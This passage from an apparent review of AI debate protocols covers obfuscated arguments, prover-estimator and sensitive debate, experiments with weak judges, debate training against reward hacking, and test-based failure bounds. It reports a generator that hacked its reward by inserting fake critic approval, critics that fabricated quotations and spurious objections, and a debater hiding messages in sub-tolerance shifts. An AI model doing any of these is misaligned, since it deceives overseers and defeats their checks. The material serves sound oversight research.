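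Under the same assumption, the judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the defender writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. The critic names one result that doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads the step's number, the result and the inputs. For a computation of s steps, that is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

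### A debate about code

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a debate might check a large change to a program. The critic starts with a counterexample, an input for which it claims a function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

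A defender can try to avoid refutation by changing what a claim means, much as Lakatos's pupil redefined "polyhedron". There are four primes up to 10, but suppose the defender claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the critic disputes the second count, the defender can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the critic objects that this counts 5 twice, the defender can say that "between" excludes 5.

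In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues respond with cross-examination. The critic asks a copy of the defender what "between" means. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original defender. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

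### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be true and independent of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably has at least one false step. But if the critic can only guess which step is false, the judge will almost certainly check a true one.

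Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated argument problem. They illustrate it with a large number x that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 4. A dishonest defender can still claim that x has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. A factor would be a counterexample that anyone could check by division. Both debaters know that one exists, but finding it means factoring x, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that being infeasible.

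A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, but Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The defender picks a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. (When A is false, logic counts "if A then F" as true.) The defender can split each statement in the same way, using new unknown statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

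The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. With both honest and obfuscated arguments, the steps the judge checks nearly always hold, and the critic says there is an error somewhere. A judge who requires the critic to name the false step will therefore accept obfuscated arguments, while one who takes the critic's word will reject honest ones. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that limited debaters can reliably establish only what they could write out and check in full, which falls well short of the original hope.

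### Writing everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that limit and require the whole argument to be written out in steps a person could judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs about T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The critic can find an error because every step is written down and the critic can predict what a human judge would say about it. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, so a person checking a long legal contract would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

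The drawback is that the argument becomes long. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

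### Probabilities in place of a counterexample

Prover-estimator debate changes what the critic has to do. The defender becomes a prover, who breaks the claim into parts, and the critic becomes an estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. The procedure is as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
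3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, which can depend on how the earlier ones turned out. A trusted random draw marks each one true or false with that probability.
4. An agreed rule works out whether the main claim follows from the results of the draw. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it got the direction wrong.
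5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When the sub-claims are simple enough, a human judge decides the last one, and the prover again gains or loses according to the estimator's error.

The payments grow each round, so an honest prover who exposes the estimator's error late in the debate more than recovers its earlier losses.

Suppose the prover splits a 1,000-step argument with exactly one false step into ten blocks of 100. The estimator assigns the first block a 9/10 probability of being sound. It assigns the second a probability of 8/9 given that the first is sound, and so on, until the tenth gets 0 given that the other nine are sound. The product of these probabilities is zero, so the estimator has indicated that the argument fails without identifying which block contains the false step.

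If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't profit from this. Suppose it says that 9/10 is too low for the first block, and that a judge could settle the matter at once. It would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it would break even. The critic now only has to give probabilities that the prover can't exploit, instead of finding the counterexample.

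Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so the prover must split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so nobody could carry out the construction on a question whose answer is unknown, and training still has to find a suitable estimator.

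### The stability condition

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning one that doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in the estimator's probabilities. If every probability changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2.

The 1,000-step argument is not stable. Lowering the probability of each step from 1 to 0.999 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.37, a fall of 0.63, whereas stability allows a fall of only about 0.0005. Even a claim that requires just two sub-claims to both be true is unstable, because a small doubt about each sub-claim produces nearly twice as much doubt about the claim. A majority vote among 99 sub-claims is much more stable. If all 99 are true and the probability of each falls from 1 to 0.9, the chance of losing the majority is practically zero.

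Without stability, an honest prover may lose because the estimator is slightly too pessimistic about many steps. This pessimism doesn't help a dishonest prover, so the stability requirement affects how many correct arguments the method can reward but not whether it rewards false ones. For code, the prover would need enough tests that the argument for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

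A prover can make an argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If a hundred tests share a mistaken assumption, they could all support the same wrong conclusion, which brings back a risk of accepting false claims.

### What sensitive debate changes

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler protocol. The defender splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case the defender loses, or draws a sub-claim at random for further debate.

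Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who draws one of the 66 at random then has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper the defender is wrong about. If the defender says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error can overturn it, and a random draw may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error.

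Sensitivity generalises this calculation. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, which is 66/17 ≈ 3.9 in the first case and 50 in the second. If errors have reversed the conclusion, drawing a sub-claim at random in proportion to these weights finds one with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

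The protocol limits sensitivity to ρ (not the same ρ as in the stability condition). In a debate with d levels, the critic has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. If each split produces 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 99³ (about 970,000) claims.

An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. If the limit is lower, the defender loses even if nobody finds the false step, but an honest argument of the same form loses too. Splitting the argument in half at each level doesn't help much, because a sensitivity of 2 over ten levels still gives a chance of only 1 in 1,024.

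The new protocol handles the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for every question rather than on average. Honest play is best for each side whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's strategy has to suit the particular prover. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only request human judgements and can't use knowledge of how people reach them. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements, including those the critic makes by imitating a human judge.

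The critic in this protocol only has to understand how the sub-claims combine. It doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. A model that was very good at finding counterexamples would therefore have no special advantage here. Li and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could use that skill.

### Honest debaters can still steer the judge

A debater who says only true things can still choose which truths to present and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that this freedom lets a debater influence the judge on other matters while still producing the right verdict.

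In a version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for uncertain human judgements, the defender reports a probability for each step, and the judge overrules a report only if its error exceeds a small tolerance, such as 1/600. The defender can therefore send a hidden message by shifting each report by less than the tolerance. Each shift carries almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

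Their partial remedy is to have the critic compare the reports with human judgements over several rounds, which makes a persistent shift easier to detect. This leaves the defender less room to steer but gives the judge more to check. An overseer who only wants to know whether a program has a bug may not mind what else the debate conveys, but this matters more if the overseer will use what they learned to make other decisions.

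### Unequal sides and imperfect training

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Later protocols relax the requirement of equal ability:

| Protocol | What the critic does | Computing power assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | picks out the false part of an argument | unlimited for both sides |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2024 | finds a wrong step in a fully written argument | about T log T steps for the honest side, unlimited for the liar |
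| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | gives probabilities the prover can't exploit | comparable to the prover's, but somewhat more |
| Sensitive debate, 2026 | calculates the odds and draws a sub-claim | enough to calculate the odds, whatever the defender's power |

These protocols don't necessarily fail when the dishonest debater is more powerful. But they all need a critic that carries out its part honestly when the defender is wrong. Training is supposed to produce such a critic by rewarding whichever debater wins, but a model may not learn a winning strategy even if one exists.

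Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They construct problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a limited number of mistakes. They also show that if d mistakes are enough to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of d × k mistakes. With k wrong labels in ordinary labelled examples, a learner can keep its mistakes only slightly above k when k is large. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often training by debate would fail in practice.

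### Proofs without an opponent

Chen and colleagues propose using one model instead of two. In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its questions. Such proofs can also verify any problem in PSPACE, but the classical methods need a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Earlier research also showed that no single-prover method works efficiently for every computation that relies on such judgements. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

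Chen and colleagues find two exceptions. In one, the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. A false result then requires many errors, so the verifier can rely on spot checks. For instance, if more than 1% of the judgements are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one error more than 95% of the time. The full method also has to check that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers.

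The other exception is information encoded as a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at relatively few points, so checking one random point usually exposes a false one. Programmers can encode a database this way, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement.

Spot-check methods don't need a refuter, and some work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The ones that need the fewest checks assume that the prover is limited to polynomial computation.

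This doesn't get around the limit on sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues show that a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its judgements has a sensitivity of at most about 100, so it already meets their kind of condition. The single-prover method also needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas debaters can create sub-claims as they go. If one error anywhere in a long chain invalidates the conclusion, and only human judgement can settle each step, somebody still has to go through the whole chain, as the critic does in doubly-efficient debate.

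## What a critic's counterexample does for a weaker judge

Debate theory assumes that the critic plays well and that the judge rules correctly on the small question left at the end. In practice, a model acting as critic may miss the flaw or invent one, and a model acting as judge may believe whichever side sounds more certain.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates between models not trained to debate. A proposer answers a question and argues for its answer. A critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge sees the question, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is right. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

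The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or a hidden solution determined which answers were right. Nobody ran code during a debate, so the judge had to trace programs by hand.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which CounterMath also uses. If 74% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer scores only about 43 out of 100.

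| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
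| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Qwen3.5-122B got about 26% of the programming problems wrong. Its judge accepted a wrong answer on 16.0% of all problems after consultancy and on 8.7% after debate. It rejected right answers about equally often in both. Adding a second consultant with its own answer didn't help significantly, so debate's benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

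### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helps a weaker judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critique rather than taking it on trust. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after receiving a critique. All five pairs involved a model that was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

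With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when only one holds. The checking rates are based on labels from Claude Opus, which read only a sample of transcripts for most pairs, and no human has verified those labels.

The researchers also gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a stronger judge and tried a simpler prompt:

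| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

The debate scores hardly change. The critic's error rates imply a macro-F1 of about 86, so a judge that ignored every argument and copied the critic's verdict would have scored slightly higher than any judge in the table. The scores therefore can't show whether critiques helped by giving the judge something to check or just by passing on a better classifier's verdict. The high checking rate for this pair favours the first explanation, but this evidence is only as reliable as the model that measured the rate.

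Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Qwen3.5-122B pair, stopping after the critic's opening cut the cost per problem from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's separate account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends auditing such a system before anyone relies on it. The overseer compares the critic's verdicts with the unaided judge's on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.

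### A failing input that decided a debate

One of the debates the paper reproduces in full depended on a single input. The program is given two numbers, n and s, and must find a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.

A tree with three nodes has only two possible shapes. Hanging two nodes from the root gives subtree sizes that sum to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and a chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For n nodes, the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s only if it was below n or above n(n + 1)/2.

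On the input n = 3, s = 3, the program goes wrong as follows:

1. It checks whether 3 is below 3 or above 6. Neither is true, so it continues.
2. It looks for the smallest number of children per node that can bring the sum down to 3. One child gives 6 and two give 5, so nothing works, but the program falls back on its default of two.
3. It hangs both remaining nodes from the root and prints "Yes".

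For the critic's input, n = 3 and s = 3, the program prints a tree with a sum of 5, but the correct output is "No". The input obeys the problem's rules, so it is a valid counterexample. Without a critic, the judge tried the three sample inputs and one easy case, then accepted the program. After the debate, the judge traced the program on the critic's input and rejected the program.

In both of their accounts, the researchers credit the critic with pointing out the flaw, but in the full transcript the critic's official position was that the program was correct. It had listed n = 2, s = 2 as an input that the program handles properly. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that the smallest sum is 2n − 1 and that the program might therefore fail on that input. It then decided to keep defending the program because it was under instructions not to change position.

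That reasoning appears in the transcript just before the speech. In its next speech, the proposer dismisses "boundary condition concerns" about the input 2, 2, so the other models had probably read the reasoning. The judge then tried a similar input and marked both the proposer and the critic wrong. A counterexample decided the case, but the critic had been arguing for the other side. A better rule would let a critic change its position when it finds a counterexample.

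Something similar happened in the puzzle debate that the paper reproduces. The critic noticed that the predicted grid contained two copies of the input, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the point, concluded that the input appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the prediction.

### Counterexamples that were not valid

In the third full debate, from the gpt-oss pair, the critic reached the right verdict with a false counterexample. The problem asks how many grid points must be blocked so that no path of single steps leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away. The program printed 4 times the smallest power of two that is at least n, and 1 when n is 0. Its output matches the three samples, which cover n = 1, 2 and 3.

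The critic attacked a program that prints 4n, which the proposer had never written, and claimed that it fails at n = 3 and n = 0. It even endorsed the proposer's formula as the correct answer. The judge saw that the objection didn't apply to the real code and accepted the program. (The paper's summary says that the code has no special case for n = 0 and that the judge imagined one, but the code in the transcript does have it.)

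The program is wrong at n = 4, the next value after the samples. It prints 16, but at least 20 points must be blocked. The points (0, 4) and (0, 5) are neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary, so at least one of them must be blocked. The same goes for (1, 3) and (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and (3, 1) and (4, 1). Quarter turns of these five pairs give 20 pairs with no point in common, and each pair needs its own blocked point. The judge correctly dismissed the critic's counterexample but wrongly concluded from this that no counterexample existed.

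The critic didn't give a valid counterexample in any of the three debates that the paper reproduces in full. Three transcripts can't show how often critics give one, but the researchers chose these three to illustrate how debate works.

Critics also reported bugs in correct programs. One critic traced a tournament program by hand without lowering a counter after each step, and reported an output of −1 where the program prints 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to correct answers on 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems but on less than 2% of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a false program trace plausible than a false rule that has to fit several worked examples.

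Judges invented bugs too. One overruled a proposer and a critic who had both rightly said a program was correct. It claimed the program would write to the wrong end of a list when an index was −1, although the preceding line of code rules that case out. Running the program would have exposed both invented bugs. The original prompt required the judge to trace an example itself and to show a failing input before rejecting a program. Removing these and other instructions to be sceptical raised the smaller Qwen judge's consultancy score by eight points, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores. Demanding a counterexample can evidently produce a false one when none exists, as it did in Drucker and Mahowald's chains of definitions.

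Running the program helps only if the expected output is right. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted wrong answers 90% of the time with debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end dates, but the test's expected output was one date short. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but the test counted them as wrong.

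### Training a generator against a critic

A critic is more likely to deceive the judge once it has been trained to win, because that training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was both the critic and the generator, which solves competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

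The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes for the generator would give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct final answers directly.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
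|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on true answers. That percentage is rough, since there was only one run with true answers and the gain is only two points. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as training went on, even though the judge gave higher and higher rewards. In most real uses nobody has the true answers, so nobody would know when to stop a run that has no critic.

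The generator trained without a critic learned to add comments to its solutions as if the judge or an imaginary critic had written them. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions did this. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed afterwards. The generator answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. It added that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name although this run had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

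A real critic could have refuted it with one example. If letters 2 and 5 are waiting at lunch, the secretary may type 5 before letter 9 arrives, which gives the order 5, 9, 2. The generator's count leaves out this order, and the correct answer is 704.

Some trained critics made objections of this kind. In one debate, the generator had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and got about 15.86. This value required three numbers to be the roots of a particular cubic equation. The critic correctly replied that the cubic has only one real root, so no such numbers exist, and the judge ruled against the generator. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the generator's answer that a rough numerical check might have missed the error.

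### How critics learned to win

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues got the results above only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. A word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The limit should matter less for a counterexample, which can be as short as "5, 9, 2", but the researchers didn't test this.

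Even with the limit, the critic learned not only to find steps that the generator had really skipped, but also to complain about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it got more reward when the judge ruled against the generator. An overseer therefore learns little from the fact that such a critic objected, and has to check the objection itself.

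When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the generator's solution and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level with the normal judge. Rebuttals may help a weak judge against a critic trained to win, although they had no measurable effect in the untrained debates.

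Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier problems that it could already mostly solve. They also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was because the problems were easy. Neither experiment isolates why only one judge became less reliable. In both, the generator improved even though some of the critic's objections were false, so a rise in accuracy isn't evidence that the critic is honest.

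Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. A critic can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge. A counterexample the judge can check ought to help most in that situation.

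### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI judges. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

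| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |

The gain for people in debate was significant, and consultancy made no significant difference. In most of the other settings, the AI judges had no comparable gain. People were still less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, though the title is easy to misread as saying that they are the better judges. They finished only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often even after getting worse. The AI judges in the table also had much less room to improve, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly.

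These debates were about facts, which a judge can't check by running code. One false view in the study was that supersonic airliners never existed. Concorde is a counterexample, but a judge who has never heard of it and has only the transcript must decide whether to believe the debater who names it. A judge allowed to look it up could verify the counterexample without relying on the debater's word.

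### Separating the case from the argument

None of these experiments compared critiques that contain a checkable case with critiques that contain only argument. Kenton and colleagues rewarded any critique that won votes. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checkable objections, such as small counterexamples, but they scored only whether the critic and the judge reached the right verdict. The strongest evidence that counterexamples themselves help comes from individual transcripts.

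Mathematics problems scored by the final answer are a poor source of better evidence. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who refutes such a step has found what Lakatos called a local counterexample, but the final answer may still be right. The judge then has to solve the problem to find out, which the critique should have made unnecessary.

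Code is more suitable, because one failing input refutes the whole program. The 216 wrong programs in UOJ-Bench, each with a nearly identical corrected version, could supply the material. A judge would see each program under several conditions, in separate conversations. In all but the first, the critic says that the program is wrong:

| What the judge sees | For a wrong program | For its corrected version |
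|---|---|---|
| no critique | nothing | nothing |
| a verdict only | "this program is wrong" | the same |
| an argument | a description of the real flaw, without an input | a description of an invented flaw |
| a valid case | an input that breaks the program, with the correct output | none exists |
| an invalid case | an input the program handles properly, with a false claim about its output | the same |

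Apart from the bare verdict, the critiques should be equally long and confident, so that the judge can't use style as a clue. The most informative comparison is between a valid and an invalid counterexample to the same wrong program. The critic's verdict is correct both times, so a judge that merely trusts the critic will reject the program equally often, while a judge that checks the counterexample will reject it more often when the input really breaks the program. Results on the corrected programs show how often an invalid counterexample leads the judge to reject a correct program.

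Comparing the judge's accuracy when given a valid counterexample with its accuracy when given an argument would show whether a specific input helps more than an accurate description of the same flaw. If the bare verdict helped as much as either, the critic would be useful only as a better classifier, and an overseer could save money by asking only for the verdict. The researchers should run each comparison twice, once with a judge that traces programs by hand and once with a judge that can execute them. Almost any judge that can execute programs should recognise a valid input, so the critic's recall would then limit the method.

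The same comparison would work in training, with two debate runs that differ only in what the critic is rewarded for. The first would reward winning the judge's votes, and the second would reward supplying an input that a checker confirms. If spurious objections come from rewarding votes, they should become rare in the second run. The generator's accuracy might rise or fall, because the critic in that run would get no reward for reporting a flaw it could describe but not demonstrate.

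## Deciding what a search has shown

Once somebody has checked a proposed counterexample, it can show that a claim is false. If the search finds nothing, the claim may still be false, and how much the result should reassure an overseer depends on how many cases the refuter tried and how good it is at finding flaws.

### Three checks on a hit

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that generates the derangements of a list, the reorderings that leave no element in its original place. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, describes a bug in this function that the library's tests missed. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original one. Given [1, 0], it accepted the unchanged list as a derangement because [1, 0] differs from the sorted list [0, 1] in both places.

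An overseer who receives this report should check three things in order:

1. The case meets the conditions. The function is supposed to work on unsorted lists, so [1, 0] is a valid input.
2. The property fails when somebody other than the refuter reruns the case, on a clean copy of the program.
3. The property is the one that was meant. A derangement has to move every item by definition, so a list can't be a derangement of itself.

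The third check comes last because it may mean asking the developers what they intended, which wastes their time if the case fails either of the other checks.

A rerun can repeat a mistake if the checker itself is faulty. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI models reviewed hardware designs, and the researchers used a simulation to determine which designs had bugs. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source, but this apparent weakness disappeared when the researchers audited the simulation. A cluster of surprising results from one source is a good reason to inspect the checker.

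Reruns are also less informative when the system under test is a language model. If a model misbehaves on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, ten reruns will almost certainly not reproduce the misbehavior, but a genuine transcript of it is still valid evidence.

A bug that Maaz and colleagues reported shows why the third check matters. Their agent tested whether a hash function in a cloud-computing tool gave different outputs for different inputs. A hash is a short code that stands for a longer piece of data. There are more possible inputs than codes, so some inputs must share a code, and no hash function can meet this requirement. The agent had still found a real bug, because this function gave every list the same code.

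### Repairing the claim

Suppose the claim is that a program returns the average of any list of numbers, and the refuter reports that the program crashes on the empty list. The counterexample is valid but trivial, since an empty list has no average. The overseer should restrict the claim to non-empty lists and search again, because a refuter that stopped at the empty list may not have tried anything else.

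Other repairs involve choosing whether to change the program or the claim about it. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search found the middle of a range by adding two positions, and the sum could be too large for a 32-bit number in arrays of more than about a billion items. Developers could fix the search or claim only that it works on smaller arrays. The narrower claim is honest if users can see the limit. Either way, the repair should deal with the whole class of failing cases, and the overseer should rerun any earlier counterexamples that the new claim still covers.

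### No failures in n tests

Now suppose the search found nothing. If each independent test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in property-based testing. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the tests would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

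| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that medicine uses the same rule for side effects that no one in a drug trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to a checker. If it recognises only a share c of the failures, the tests put a limit on c × p, so the upper bound on p rises to 3/(cn). With 10,000 tests and a checker that misses half the failures, the bound is 0.06%.

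Williams and colleagues audited ChatGPT by looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 items of real GPT-5.4 traffic, and found none. They had assumed in advance that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. On those assumptions, the result rules out any new kind more common than 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, with 95% confidence. The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower, but only for a single kind of misbehaviour and an audit that never misses a case. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the method would have caught in an earlier model.

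All these bounds hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewording can greatly change a failure rate. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. Ten thousand tests of the original wording would almost certainly have found no failures, and the 0.03% bound would have been correct for that wording but far too low for the worst rewording.

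### Forecasting failures too rare to see

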